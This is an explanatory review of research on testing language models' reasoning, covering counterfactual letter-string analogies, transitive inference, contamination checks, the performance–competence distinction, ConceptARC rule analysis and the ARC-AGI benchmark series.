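P(answer | A) / P(answer | B)

Suppose a system using the new alphabet would answer q r s b 90% of the time, and one using the ordinary alphabet would do so 5% of the time, by accident. That answer multiplies the odds that the system is using the new alphabet by 18. For i j k m the two probabilities are about equal, so the ratio is close to 1, and a thousand such items would not help tell the two apart. The third answer, q r s e, isn't really a mistake, because the rule "change the last letter to e" also fits the example, though it is less abstract than the rule most people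 prefer.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024) ran this kind of test in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, using 28 alphabets with 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters moved, and others made of symbols. They gave the problems to 263 people and to GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On the simplest problems, people averaged 75% correct across all alphabets, compared with 49% for GPT-3, 35% for GPT-3.5 and 45% for GPT-4. People did about equally well with every kind of alphabet, but the models got worse when the alphabet changed, especially with symbols. On the hardest problems, neither people nor models did well with any alphabet, so those results are little help in telling strategies apart.

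To check whether the models understood the new alphabets, Lewis and Mitchell asked them which letter came before or after another. When the letters had moved, GPT-4 named the next one correctly every time and the previous one 97% of the time. GPT-3.5 named the previous letter correctly only 75% of the time, so its failures are harder to interpret. Some of the GPT models' wrong answers to the analogy problems used the ordinary alphabet, as in q r s u, which very few people's did. About 39% of people's errors followed a different but valid rule, compared with 22% of GPT-4's and 6% of GPT-3's.

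### The argument about counting

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, responded to an earlier version of this study and to Hodel and West's study. They argued that a solver must work out each letter's position in the new alphabet, and that language models are bad at counting. If so, a model could understand the analogy and still fail, which would be a failure of performance rather than competence.

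To test this, they used a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. One problem, in a thoroughly shuffled alphabet, changed q a h v to q a h m. GPT-4's program looked up the positions and found that the last letter had moved from 15 to 17. GPT-4 then moved the last letter of k w b f two places along and correctly answered k w b t. It solved 70 of 120 problems, doing about as well as the human participants. Without code, it did significantly worse than the participants.

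Lewis and Mitchell replied that nobody needs to know that b is the sixth letter to see what comes after it, and that Hofstadter's puzzles were never meant to involve arithmetic. Their check supports them on single-step problems, since GPT-4 could name the next letter almost perfectly. Webb and colleagues have a better case on problems with steps of two. On one type of these, GPT-4 solved only one problem out of ten, and it used code to find the step size for that one.

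Neither side discusses the fact that the two versions of the experiment differed in written reasoning as well as code. In the version without code, Webb and colleagues told GPT-4 to give only the answer. In the version with code, it usually also wrote out its reasoning at length. The improvement could have come from the counting, the written reasoning or both, and a version with written reasoning but no code would have helped to separate them. Even so, the result shows that GPT-4's failures depended a great deal on the conditions under which it answered.

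These results cover older models, from 2022 to early 2024. Lewis and Mitchell deliberately left out models trained to reason at length before answering, which have the benefit of written reasoning by default. Such models may not fail on the same problems. Mitchell's group has since tested some of them, including OpenAI's o3, but on a set of visual puzzles called ConceptARC.

### Children, adults and models

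Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, made the comparison with people more demanding by including children. The study appeared in a journal in 2026, although its models are from 2024. The researchers gave five letter-string problems to 42 children aged 7 to 9 and 62 adults, first in the Latin alphabet, then in Greek letters and finally in an invented list of symbols. Each model solved slightly different versions of the problems in more than 50 separate runs. The percentages of correct answers were:

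| Group | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88 | 91 | 89 |
| Children | 62 | 66 | 67 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 63 | 48 |
| Claude 3.5 | 68 | 62 | 46 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79 | 74 | 27 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60 | 39 | 14 |

If the test had used only the Latin alphabet, GPT-4o would have looked like an adult and Claude 3.5 like a child. Every model's accuracy fell when the symbols became unfamiliar, but the children's did not. This difference is better evidence that their strategies differ than a gap in total scores would be, because the children found the problems hard to begin with.

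Stevenson and colleagues also tested whether the models could follow the order of each alphabet, by asking for the letters one or two places before and after a given letter. Claude 3.5 did about equally well in all three alphabets, so an inability to follow the order does not explain why its analogies got worse. It might explain Llama's decline, because Llama's accuracy fell with symbols in both tasks. Models can therefore show the same pattern of scores for different reasons.

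The test conditions differed somewhat between the models and people. The models saw the names of Greek letters, such as "alpha", where people saw the letters themselves, and they received a worked example that people did not. The models also had to answer within ten tokens, which left almost no room for intermediate steps, while people could take time to think. The results therefore show what these models could do with an immediate answer.

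### Transitive inference

If A is bigger than B and B is bigger than C, then A is bigger than C. Psychologists have studied this kind of conclusion, called transitive inference, in animals from rats to wasps. Rane and colleagues used it to test GPT-4o and report the results in the preprint of *Position*.

In the first experiment, GPT-4o received six statements that placed seven items in order, then answered questions about pairs of items. It was right 97% of the time when the items were animals in their real order of size, 92% when they were random strings of letters, and 78% when they were animals in the wrong order, with smaller ones described as bigger. The logic is identical in all three versions, so GPT-4o probably also used information about animals from its training, which helped in the first version and interfered in the last. But accuracy varied a lot in the last version, and 78%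 is still well above chance, so GPT-4o cannot have relied only on that information.

GPT-4o also did better on items further apart in the order. People, pigeons and macaques show the same effect, but this does not mean they share a mechanism, because researchers have explained the effect in animals both with rules and with simple learned associations.

The second experiment followed a standard design for animal studies. In each trial, GPT-4o chose between two unrelated words and was told whether its choice was correct. Seven words, A to G, formed six training pairs. A was correct when paired with B, B when paired with C, and so on. After 60 training trials, the researchers tested new pairs such as B and F, which had each been correct in one training pair and wrong in another. They left out A, which had always been correct, and G, which had always been wrong, because a subject could get pairs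 with those words right just by remembering which words had been correct.

GPT-4o learned the training pairs within three to five trials but got only 40% of the new pairs right, where guessing would give 50%. The preprint concludes that the model has no general ability for transitive inference, which seems too strong. The task removed not only words such as "bigger" but also any statement that the seven words formed an order. Without that statement, treating every pair as a separate fact isn't a logical mistake, because not all relations are transitive. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, rock beats scissors and scissors beat paper, but rock does not beat paper. The result is better evidence that GPT-4o did not look for an order unprompted, whereas many animals appear to do so.

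*CheeseBench* (2026) adapts published rodent experiments for language models, which receive only a numerical reward and no task-specific instructions.

### Contamination

A model may have seen a test's questions in training, which researchers call contamination, so its right answers may come from memory. Every copy of the test on the internet makes this more likely. Through approximate retrieval, a model can also piece together an answer from similar questions without having seen the exact one.

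The most direct check for memorisation is to write new items of the same kind and compare the scores. Webb and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4 with training data up to December 2023, which could have included the problems Hodel and West published that August. They therefore made new problems with a different shuffled alphabet. GPT-4 with code did almost equally well on these, so it had not simply memorised the published answers.

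Another check is to compare a model trained before a test's publication with one trained after it. Webb and colleagues also did this, using an older GPT-4 whose training data ended in April 2023, and found no significant difference. But they compared the models without code, when both did badly. Only the new alphabet tests the result that was in question, which is the good performance with code.

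Testers can also write questions that a model can't answer from stored knowledge. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) uses transitive-inference questions about made-up names, so a model has to rely on the facts in the question. Rane and colleagues' reversed animals instead test whether a model can ignore its stored knowledge when it conflicts with those facts.

Passing these checks does not rule out every shortcut. Webb, Holyoak and Lu had designed one of their original tests from scratch, a grid of digits with one missing, always at the bottom right. GPT-3 did better on it than people. When Lewis and Mitchell moved the gap to other positions, GPT-4's accuracy dropped from 81% to 48%, while people's went from 72% to 77%. In a separate check, GPT-4 had located the gap correctly nine times out of nine. When Lewis and Mitchell instead replaced the digits with symbols, its accuracy barely changed.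 GPT-4 evidently depended on the position of the gap, perhaps because a gap at the end turns the puzzle into a text to continue.

### Variants that do not match

A lower score on a new version of a test is evidence about strategy only if the new version is otherwise equally hard. If it requires an additional skill or uses a confusing format, the score may fall for reasons unrelated to the rival strategy, which is the issue in the argument about counting.

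Human results can show that two versions of a test are poorly matched in difficulty. When Lewis and Mitchell combined symbol alphabets with slightly harder letter-string problems, people's accuracy also fell substantially, so the models' failures there are weak evidence of a non-human strategy. Both GPT-4 and people also did worse on a story-analogy test after Lewis and Mitchell reworded the stories to remove similarities in phrasing that might have pointed to the right answer. GPT-4 dropped from 86% to 72%, and people from 78% to 70%. With only 18 stories, the difference between the two declines could easily be due to chance.

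Testing people is not a sufficient check, though, because a change that is trivial for them may be hard for a model for an irrelevant reason, such as how it splits text into tokens. Testers therefore also need to measure the extra skill the variant requires separately, as Lewis and Mitchell did when they asked for the next letter. If the model has that skill and still fails the full problem, the variant's extra demand is probably not the cause.

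The scoring can also be at fault. In one of Webb and colleagues' problems, x k l y w changes to x y l k w. This puts the letters into the order of the shuffled alphabet, but it also swaps the second and fourth letters. The answer key accepted only the first rule. Of GPT-4's 50 errors with code, 23 followed a valid alternative rule like this one, including all ten of its errors on one type of problem. It would have been a mistake to count those answers as failures of reasoning.

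## Separating what a system can do from what a test shows

When the developmental psychologist Jean Piaget covered a toy with a cloth, infants younger than about nine months did not search for it. He concluded that they did not yet understand object permanence, the fact that things continue to exist when out of sight. But to find the toy, an infant also has to remember it and coordinate the movements to uncover it. As Mitchell recounts in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, many later researchers attributed the failure to these other requirements.

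Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman measured how long five-month-olds looked at a screen that swung back and forth like a drawbridge. After the infants had watched the screen move, the researchers put a box behind it. The infants looked longer when the screen seemed to pass through the hidden box than when it stopped on reaching it, as if they expected the box still to be there. A control condition with the box beside the screen, out of its path, supported this interpretation.

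Psychologists describe such cases by distinguishing performance from competence, a distinction that goes back to Noam Chomsky. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, define the two terms so that they also apply to machines. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success on a task, and competence is its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student without competence can pass an exam by cheating, and a competent student can fail because of nerves. Researchers can therefore wrongly credit a system with an ability because it scored well, or wrongly deny it an ability because something about the test interfered, which Millière and Rathkopf call "auxiliary oversight". They think that people who study language models guard mostly against the first mistake.

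The phrase "under ideal conditions" could excuse any failure, since one can always imagine better conditions. Millière and Rathkopf say that a requirement of the test excuses a failure only if it actually lowers performance and is conceptually independent of the ability being tested. The first condition is easy to check if the tester can remove the requirement and see whether the failure goes away. The tester has to argue for the second. In a test of arithmetic, for example, larger numbers make the arithmetic itself harder, whereas presenting the sums as word problems adds a demand for reading comprehension.

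### Grammar in the probabilities but not in the answers

Language models offer an unusual way to remove a requirement, because a researcher can read their probabilities directly instead of asking them a question. The log probability of a sentence with tokens t₁ to tₙ is the sum

log P(sentence) = Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

To test whether a language model knows grammar, researchers give it two sentences that differ in one respect, such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs". The model succeeds if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Sentence length and most of the vocabulary cannot explain the difference in probability, because they are the same in both sentences.

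The alternative is to show the model both sentences and ask which is more grammatical. To answer, the model has to interpret the question and connect its knowledge of grammar to the labels "1" and "2". Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, found that these judgements were generally worse than the direct measurements. They concluded that a model's failure to answer such a question is not conclusive evidence that it lacks the grammatical knowledge.

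Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested whether these demands lower the performance of weaker models more, as they do for younger children. They used 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, none trained further after the initial text prediction. They asked about each pair of sentences in both orders, so that a preference for "1" would not help. The direct comparison generally gave higher accuracy than asking. When asked, the Pythia and OLMo models did hardly better than guessing.

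Hu and Frank measured the difference between the two methods, which they call the demand gap, in log odds:

gap = ln[a / (1 − a)] − ln[b / (1 − b)]

where *a* is the accuracy on the less demanding test and *b* is the accuracy on the more demanding one. If a small model scores 80% and 60%, the gap is about 0.98. If a large one scores 95% and 90%, it is about 0.75. The gap tended to shrink as models grew. The evidence was clearer for predicting words and solving analogies than for grammar, where the effect was only just statistically significant and hardly appeared in the Pythia and OLMo families. Hu and Frank also followed one OLMo model through its training, and the less demanding tests of analogy and word prediction showed improvement earlier. An ability that seems to emerge suddenly in large models may therefore have been present in smaller ones that could not cope with the test.

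Making a test less demanding can also make a system seem more capable than it is. In one of Hu and Frank's problems, a chair and a coat together cost $13, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but many people first think of $3. A model passed the less demanding version if it gave the right answer a higher probability than the intuitive one. Small models gave the right answer a slightly higher probability, but they gave atypical answers a far higher probability than either. Their success is therefore poor evidence that they could solve the problem.

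### Unequal help and limited computation

Comparisons between people and models are especially likely to mislead if the two receive different amounts of help. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study by Lakretz and colleagues in which people did better than language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in sentences with nested clauses. The people had received instructions, practice and feedback, but the models had not. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the models' prompts, they did as well as people or better, even on sentences more deeply nested than those the people had seen.

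A system may also need more computation than the test allows. Models trained to reason can fail on a problem that they solve when allowed to write a long intermediate text. Millière and Rathkopf give another example from Huginn-0125, an experimental model that can repeat its internal processing without writing anything. The model has to complete a sentence by naming what was too big when someone putting glow sticks in jars needed larger jars. After a few repetitions it ranks "jars" higher, and after more it ranks "glow sticks", the correct answer, higher.

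Millière and Rathkopf regard the early failure as a bottleneck that concealed the model's competence. One could also say that the model has the ability only with enough repetitions. Both descriptions fit every result, so researchers making a claim about such a model should state how much computation it covers, just as they should state whether the model had access to tools.

### ConceptARC: one puzzle and four rules

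The most detailed attempt to measure both mistakes at once uses the puzzles in ConceptARC, a simpler relative of François Chollet's abstract-reasoning benchmark ARC. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, the second a transformed version of the first. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ConceptARC has ten puzzles for each of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". Each puzzle has three test grids, which makes 480 tasks.

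Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, a study they revised in 2026, gave these tasks to OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The models received each task either as text, with a number from 0 to 9 for each colour, or as images. They had to return both the finished grid and the rule in words. For comparison, the researchers used answers and rules from an earlier study in which people had seen the puzzles as images. They then sorted the rules into three classes:

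- An **intended** rule uses the concept the puzzle's designers had in mind.
- An **unintended** rule fits all the examples but misses that concept.
- An **incorrect** rule does not fit the examples.

In one puzzle, the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects from a grid. One person wrote exactly that, and Claude gave the same rule with "coloured regions" in place of objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, breaking ties by colour number, and remove the first two. This fitted the examples, but Gemini's finished grid was wrong. o3's rule was to remove every shape of the smallest size, which did not fit all the examples.

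Three invented grids show how these rules can agree and then come apart. Each contains three shapes, one above the other:

| Sizes from top to bottom | Person and Claude remove | Gemini's rule removes | o3's rule removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 6 and 3 cells | Top and bottom | Top and bottom | Top and bottom |
| 3, 6 and 4 cells | Top and bottom | Top and bottom | Top only |
| 5, 2 and 6 cells | Top and bottom | Top and middle | Middle only |

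If a benchmark contained only grids like the one in the first row, all four solvers would get full marks.

An unintended rule can also produce the right grid. In another puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the colours that appeared least often, sort their numbers and return the second smallest. For a row coded 3, 5, 7, this gives 5, which is correct. For 5, 3, 7, it would still give 5, although the correct answer is 3.

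### What the scores left out

The table gives results for models that could use a medium amount of reasoning and run Python code. The last column combines the rules for correct and wrong grids. For people and for models given text, these totals combine percentages that Beger and colleagues report separately.

| Solver | Correct grids | Correct grids with an unintended or incorrect rule | Intended rules in all tasks |
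|---|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 75.6% | 27% | 57% |
| Claude, text | 55.0% | 19% | 57% |
| Gemini, text | 60.4% | 28% | 46% |
| o3, images | 29.2% | 30% | 40.0% |
| Claude, images | 6.9% | 39% | 14.4% |
| Gemini, images | 5.8% | 21% | 23.5% |
| People, images | 73% | 7% | At least 54% |

Judged only by correct grids, o3 slightly outperformed people when it received text. But about 27% of its correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% of people's. Beger and colleagues conclude that accuracy overestimates the models' capacity for humanlike abstraction when they receive text. Checking the rules also changes the comparison between models, because Claude produced far fewer correct grids than o3 but stated the intended rule just as often.

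Part of Claude's problem was formatting. It sometimes put commas or brackets in its grids, and the standard scoring counted these answers as wrong, even though formatting is not part of the concepts being tested, such as "inside". In the version without Python, accepting these formats raised its accuracy from 60.2% to 72.5%.

With images, the scores instead understated how often the models found the intended rule. o3 stated the intended rule in 40.0% of tasks but produced the correct grid in only 29.2%, and when it stated the intended rule, it still got the grid wrong nearly half the time. The models often misjudged the size of the grid or put shapes slightly out of place. Beger and colleagues found visual errors in about half of o3's answers to image tasks and three quarters of Gemini's. Access to Python raised o3's share of correct grids from 5.6% to 29.2%, probably because it let o3 use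 image-processing software.

Results for individual concepts suggest that the size of the answer also matters. Given puzzles as text, o3 scored 80% on those about counting, compared with 61% for people, but only 47% on those about cleaning up a pattern, compared with 89% for people. The answer to a counting puzzle is often only a short row of cells, whereas a clean-up puzzle requires the solver to reproduce most of a grid. Answer size can't be the whole explanation, though, because when models given text found a rule that fitted the examples of a clean-up puzzle, the rule was unintended about half the time.

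### How far the comparison holds

People saw colours while the models read numbers, so people could not sort the colours by their numeric codes. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that people might use some of the same shortcuts if they had to work from numbers. They reply that others had treated high scores on this numerical version as evidence of humanlike abstraction, and that they are disputing that inference. The reply is fair, but the gap between 27% and 7% may still partly reflect the format of the puzzles.

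In a preliminary test with a later model, GPT-5.2, Beger and colleagues replaced the ten digits with symbols such as "!" and "&". Accuracy on the first version of ARC fell by about 14 percentage points in each of two runs. The choice of symbols should not matter to a solver that has grasped the rule, and they suspect that training on such puzzles had adapted the model to the usual digits. The new symbols might also have changed how the model's software splits the grid into tokens, which they did not test separately.

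The human figures are also incomplete. The earlier study collected no rules for wrong grids, and about 19% of the rules for correct grids were missing or too unclear to classify. If all of these had been unintended or incorrect, the human share would rise from 7% to 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is unlikely, since people who describe a rule vaguely may well have understood the puzzle. Leaving out the unclassified rules puts the human share at 9%.

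Classifying the rules required judgement, and pairs of annotators agreed on average 85% of the time on a sample of 192 rules. When the researchers ran 48 tasks three times, the proportions of the three kinds of rule remained stable, but a model's rule received the same label all three times in only 54% to 56% of tasks. The percentages therefore describe a model's tendencies over many tasks, and a single answer is weak evidence that the model has a settled strategy for that task.

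By Hu and Frank's reasoning, putting a rule into words is also a demand on the model, so a model might use the intended concept but describe it badly. Beger and colleagues found that the stated rules matched the finished grids in more than 90% of the cases they examined. This makes the rules useful evidence, though a rule can describe an answer accurately without having produced it.

The three models date from 2025, and the researchers did not test their highest reasoning settings. Newer models may state the intended rules more often.

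### How people solve these puzzles

Beger and colleagues compare the models with the concepts the designers intended, but people do not always find those concepts either. In *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving*, Ahn, Do and colleagues (2026) recorded every change people made to the grid while working on 75 ARC puzzles. With up to three attempts at each puzzle, a supervised group of 40 people solved about 90%, and an online group of 220 solved about 80%.

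To measure how similarly two people worked, the researchers treated each person's changes as a set, in which every element records a cell's position and its new colour. They then computed the Jaccard similarity of the two sets:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If two people each colour four cells and three of those changes match, they have made five distinct changes between them, and the similarity is 3/5, or 0.6. In the online group, average similarity tended to be lower on harder puzzles (r = −0.83). Ahn and colleagues interpret this as a greater variety of strategies. But people also give more wrong answers to hard puzzles, and different answers require different changes, so some of the correlation may come from the variety of final grids.

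Many people made the same mistakes. In one puzzle about completing a rotated pattern, 54 people in the online group submitted the correct grid on their first attempt, but more submitted one of three common wrong grids. The examples evidently led many people to the same wrong rule. A model that misses the designers' concept may therefore still resemble people, and a stricter comparison would check whether it makes the same mistakes.

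### Reading the errors

Errors can also reveal influences unrelated to human habits. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy, Yao and colleagues reported the GPT-4 results on counting letters and decoding ciphers described earlier. Autoregression here means predicting the next word. They argue that researchers should ask what problem a system developed to solve, as biologists do with animals. For example, Clark's nutcracker, which stores thousands of seeds a year, has a better spatial memory than scrub jays, which depend much less on stored food.

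McCoy and colleagues predicted that training on text prediction would affect accuracy in three ways, and tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks. The method is to keep the required procedure as similar as possible and vary only the probability of the task, the answer or the input. GPT-4's results included the following:

| What varied | Task | Accuracy, more common or probable | Accuracy, less common or probable |
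|---|---|---|---|
| The task | Translating into a variant of Pig Latin | 42% | 23% |
| The answer | Reversing a sequence of words | 97% | 53% |
| The input | Encoding a sentence in a cipher | 21% | 11% |

The wrong answers also contain clues. One task was to decode a sentence by moving each letter back a fixed number of places in the alphabet. A shift of 13 is over 100 times more common in internet text than a shift of 12. GPT-4 correctly produced "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." when the shift was 13, but it decoded the same sentence as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." when the shift was 12.

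Someone who makes a slip while decoding one letter at a time would normally produce a misspelled word. GPT-4 instead produced a fluent sentence with a different meaning, as one would expect if the probability of the sentence had outweighed the information in the cipher. A simple slip in a general procedure for shifting letters is therefore an unlikely explanation, but we can't tell from the error whether GPT-4 lacked such a procedure or had one that another process overrode.

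A follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), repeated the analysis with OpenAI's o1, an early model trained specifically to reason. o1 did substantially better than earlier models in many of the tests but still showed the same kinds of sensitivity to probability. Both studies used models that are now at least two years old, so new tests are needed to measure how sensitive current systems are.

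### Competence that differs from ours

A model that uses a different strategy from people does not necessarily lack competence. Millière and Rathkopf call the assumption that it does "mechanistic chauvinism". They imagine a language model that has learned a general method of addition unlike the one people use. The method works for new numbers, unlike a table of memorised sums, which would fail in the same way as LOOK-UP, so they see no reason to deny that the model can add. In their view, competence depends on how general and flexible the strategy is.

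Millière and Rathkopf consider the objection that human cognition may be the only suitable standard, since humans are the only undisputed example of thought that uses language and language models learn from human text. They agree that research has to start from human abilities, but they treat these as a guide to what to look for, which researchers may revise. They reject the idea that a system must share every feature of the human version of an ability to have that ability.

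The unintended rules in ConceptARC are a good test of this argument. Some clearly fail the standard of generality. In a puzzle about above and below, o3's rule recoloured cells according to which colour had the largest numeric code. The codes are arbitrary, so reassigning them would break the rule without changing the puzzle.

In a less obvious case, Claude's rule for a puzzle about overlapping shapes identified the bottom shape by its density, the number of visible cells divided by the area of the smallest rectangle around them. A partly covered shape often has a low density, and the rule would have worked on all three of the puzzle's test grids. It would fail if the bottom shape were only slightly covered and a shape above it had large holes. A tester would have to make new grids to detect this flaw.

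Gemini's rule for a puzzle about inside and outside is harder to dismiss. It removed any magenta cell that touched a black area connected to the edge of the grid. This is close to defining "outside" as the region one can reach from the edge without crossing a boundary. The rule does not depend on the shapes' position or size, or on which numbers stand for the colours. It would wrongly leave the centre of a solid 3-by-3 magenta block in place, because that cell touches only other magenta cells. Adding a few words would fix this, and the result would be a general method that many people would probably never think of.

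Beger and colleagues describe such rules as a mismatch with the intended concepts, not as mistakes. They accept that non-human strategies can be useful, for example for finding new patterns in proteins, but say that people need to be able to predict how a system will generalise and to understand its explanations. However, the label "unintended" covers both Gemini's nearly general rule and o3's dependence on colour codes, which differ greatly in how far they would generalise.

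Researchers could separate these cases by turning each stated rule into a program and running it on new grids that vary the colour codes, the sizes of the shapes and anything else the rule relies on. If the rule kept working and the model also applied it correctly itself, that would be evidence of a general strategy, at least for the range of grids tested.

Whether such a rule counts as a success depends on the claim. ARC's designer meant it to measure a humanlike form of intelligence, so for that purpose an unintended rule is a failure even if it is perfectly general. The rule would count as a success if the claim were only that a model can infer general rules from a few examples. When o3 was given the tasks as text, 21% of its correct grids came with unintended rules, and nobody has yet reported how many of those rules would pass such a test.

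## Benchmarks that measure abilities and learning instead of one total

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, scored 79.8% on AIME, but this total is little help in predicting which questions it would get right or how it would do on another mathematics test. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to argue that a total depends on both the system and the test items. For example, if a designer puts ten simple sums into each item and gives credit only when all ten answers are right, a model that gets each sum right 95% of the time would pass only about 60% of the items, although the sums are no harder.

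A total also combines different abilities. Zhou and colleagues found that a set of civil service exam questions meant to measure logical reasoning demands considerable competence in several other abilities. Three benchmarks of reasoning about time had a different fault. Their items covered too narrow a range of difficulty to show how far a system's ability extended.

### Rating what an item demands

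Zhou and colleagues, in a study published in *Nature* in April 2026, propose rating every item on the same fixed scales. The March 2025 preprint has 18 scales. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover how unusual the item is and how long it would take a competent person. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to "5 or above". A story about someone with a false belief might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A separate measure records how hard it is to guess the answer.

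The researchers had GPT-4o rate 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. Its agreement with a consensus of five people averaged 0.86, where 1 is perfect. They then ran 15 language models on the items and plotted each model's success rate against the level of demand on each scale. Most items involve several demands, so they included an item at level 4 on one scale in that scale's plot only if it was no higher than 4 on the others.

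To each plot they fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near-certain success to near-certain failure:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(k(d − a)))

where *d* is the demand, *k* is the steepness of the curve and *a* is the system's ability, the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. On knowledge of the natural sciences, Llama 3.1 405B answered 62% of the plotted items correctly and had an ability of 4.3. If someone added 500 copies of every level-5 item, its total would fall below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3.

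The estimates are less reliable at the top of the scales. The best models still succeeded on many level-5 items, and the researchers fitted the curves with an extra point that assumes no success at level 20. That point carried half the total weight, so any ability estimate above 5 depends heavily on this assumption.

### An illustration with two demands

As an invented example, suppose model X has an ability of 5 in logical reasoning and 3 in scientific knowledge, model Y has the reverse, and every curve has a steepness of 2. If either demand can cause a failure independently of the other, the chance of success on an item is the product of the probabilities of meeting each demand.

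| Item | Reasoning demand | Knowledge demand | X succeeds | Y succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzle | 4 | 1 | 86% | 12% |
| Science fact | 1 | 4 | 12% | 86% |
| New item: puzzle with some science | 4 | 2 | 78% | 12% |

For example, X has a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(2(4 − 5))) = 0.88 of handling the logic puzzle's reasoning and 0.98 of having the knowledge it needs, so its probability of solving the puzzle is 0.88 × 0.98 = 0.86. Both models would score 49% on a test split equally between logic puzzles and science facts, but their profiles predict very different results on the new item.

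For their actual predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, for each language model. The forest learned from the data how to combine an item's demand ratings to predict whether the model would succeed. They scored the predictions by the probability that the forest would rank a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

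The average across the 15 models, weighted towards the more accurate ones, was 0.84 for new items from familiar tasks, 0.81 when the researchers held back whole tasks from training, and 0.75 when they held back whole benchmarks. A language model trained to predict success directly from the text of the questions also reached 0.84 on familiar tasks but only 0.79 on new ones. The ratings therefore helped most on new tasks, where a tester would most want a prediction.

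### What a profile explains

The profiles help explain some differences between models. Ability on the knowledge scales depended mainly on a model's size. Training for reasoning clearly improved logical and quantitative reasoning, picking out relevant information, and understanding other minds, though only about 300 items tested understanding of other minds. The newest models in the study were OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's small reasoning models, so the battery would need harder items to measure current systems well.

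Zhou and colleagues describe their method as giving causal explanations. If an item demands level 4 of an ability and the system's level is 2, the shortfall explains the failure. This explanation is informative when the profile comes from other items, because it could have turned out wrong. But it does not describe a mechanism, since the ability level summarizes earlier successes and failures. LOOK-UP and EQUATION, the two imaginary programs that predict falling distances, could have the same profile on a suitable set of questions.

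The scales also describe an item's demands in human terms. They were based on a list of abilities inspired by research on people, animals and AI, and a system that solves a logic puzzle in an unfamiliar way would just appear strong in logical reasoning. Prediction errors may be more useful for finding such a system. If a model repeatedly fails items that it should pass according to its profile, those items are good candidates for a controlled test of its strategy.

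### Intelligence as efficient learning

A profile also leaves out how much experience the system needed to acquire its abilities. Suppose two players are equally good at a new board game, one after ten games and the other after ten thousand. A test of skill gives them the same score, although the first learned far more from each game. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet proposed to measure this difference by defining intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. If developers can produce a skill by supplying enough training data, the skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence in this sense.

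ARC, the set of grid puzzles that Chollet published with this definition, gives the solver only a few examples of each rule. Its designers tried to make every puzzle different and to require no knowledge beyond simple notions such as objects and shapes. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, now maintains the series. According to its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the best entry in a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the private puzzles, mostly by trying huge numbers of small programs. In 2024, systems that continued training during the test reached 53.5%.

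That December, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 88% on what is now called ARC-AGI-1. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) points out that this result is not comparable with earlier ones because o3 used far more computation. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with puzzles that take people about 300 seconds on average, compared with 30 for ARC-AGI-1. The competition winner that year scored 24%. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a commercial system that repeatedly revised its own programs reached 54%, for $30 per puzzle.

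The foundation suspects that these puzzles are no longer new to companies' models. A developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train on millions of them. As evidence, the foundation cites a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think in which the model used the benchmark's standard code for colours in its reasoning, although the prompt had not mentioned the code or the benchmark. This shows that the model was familiar with the format, but not how much of its score came from that familiarity.

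### Learning an unfamiliar game

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or select a cell. The player isn't told what the keys do or what counts as winning, and has to explore, work out the rules, infer the goal and plan how to reach it. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The games avoid words, numbers and familiar symbols.

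The foundation tested each candidate game on ten members of the public and kept it only if at least two solved every level on the first attempt. Its claim that people can solve 100% of the games is based on this rule and does not mean that a typical person scores 100%.

The score compares the number of actions a system takes on a level, *a*, with a human baseline, *h*, which is roughly the median among the people who completed it:

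level score = min(1.15, h/a)²

If people need 10 actions to complete a level and a system needs 20, the system gets 25% for that level. If it needs 50, it gets 4%. Later levels count for more, so the levels in a five-level game have weights of 1 to 5. A system that completes the first three as efficiently as people but fails the other two gets (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%, for the game.

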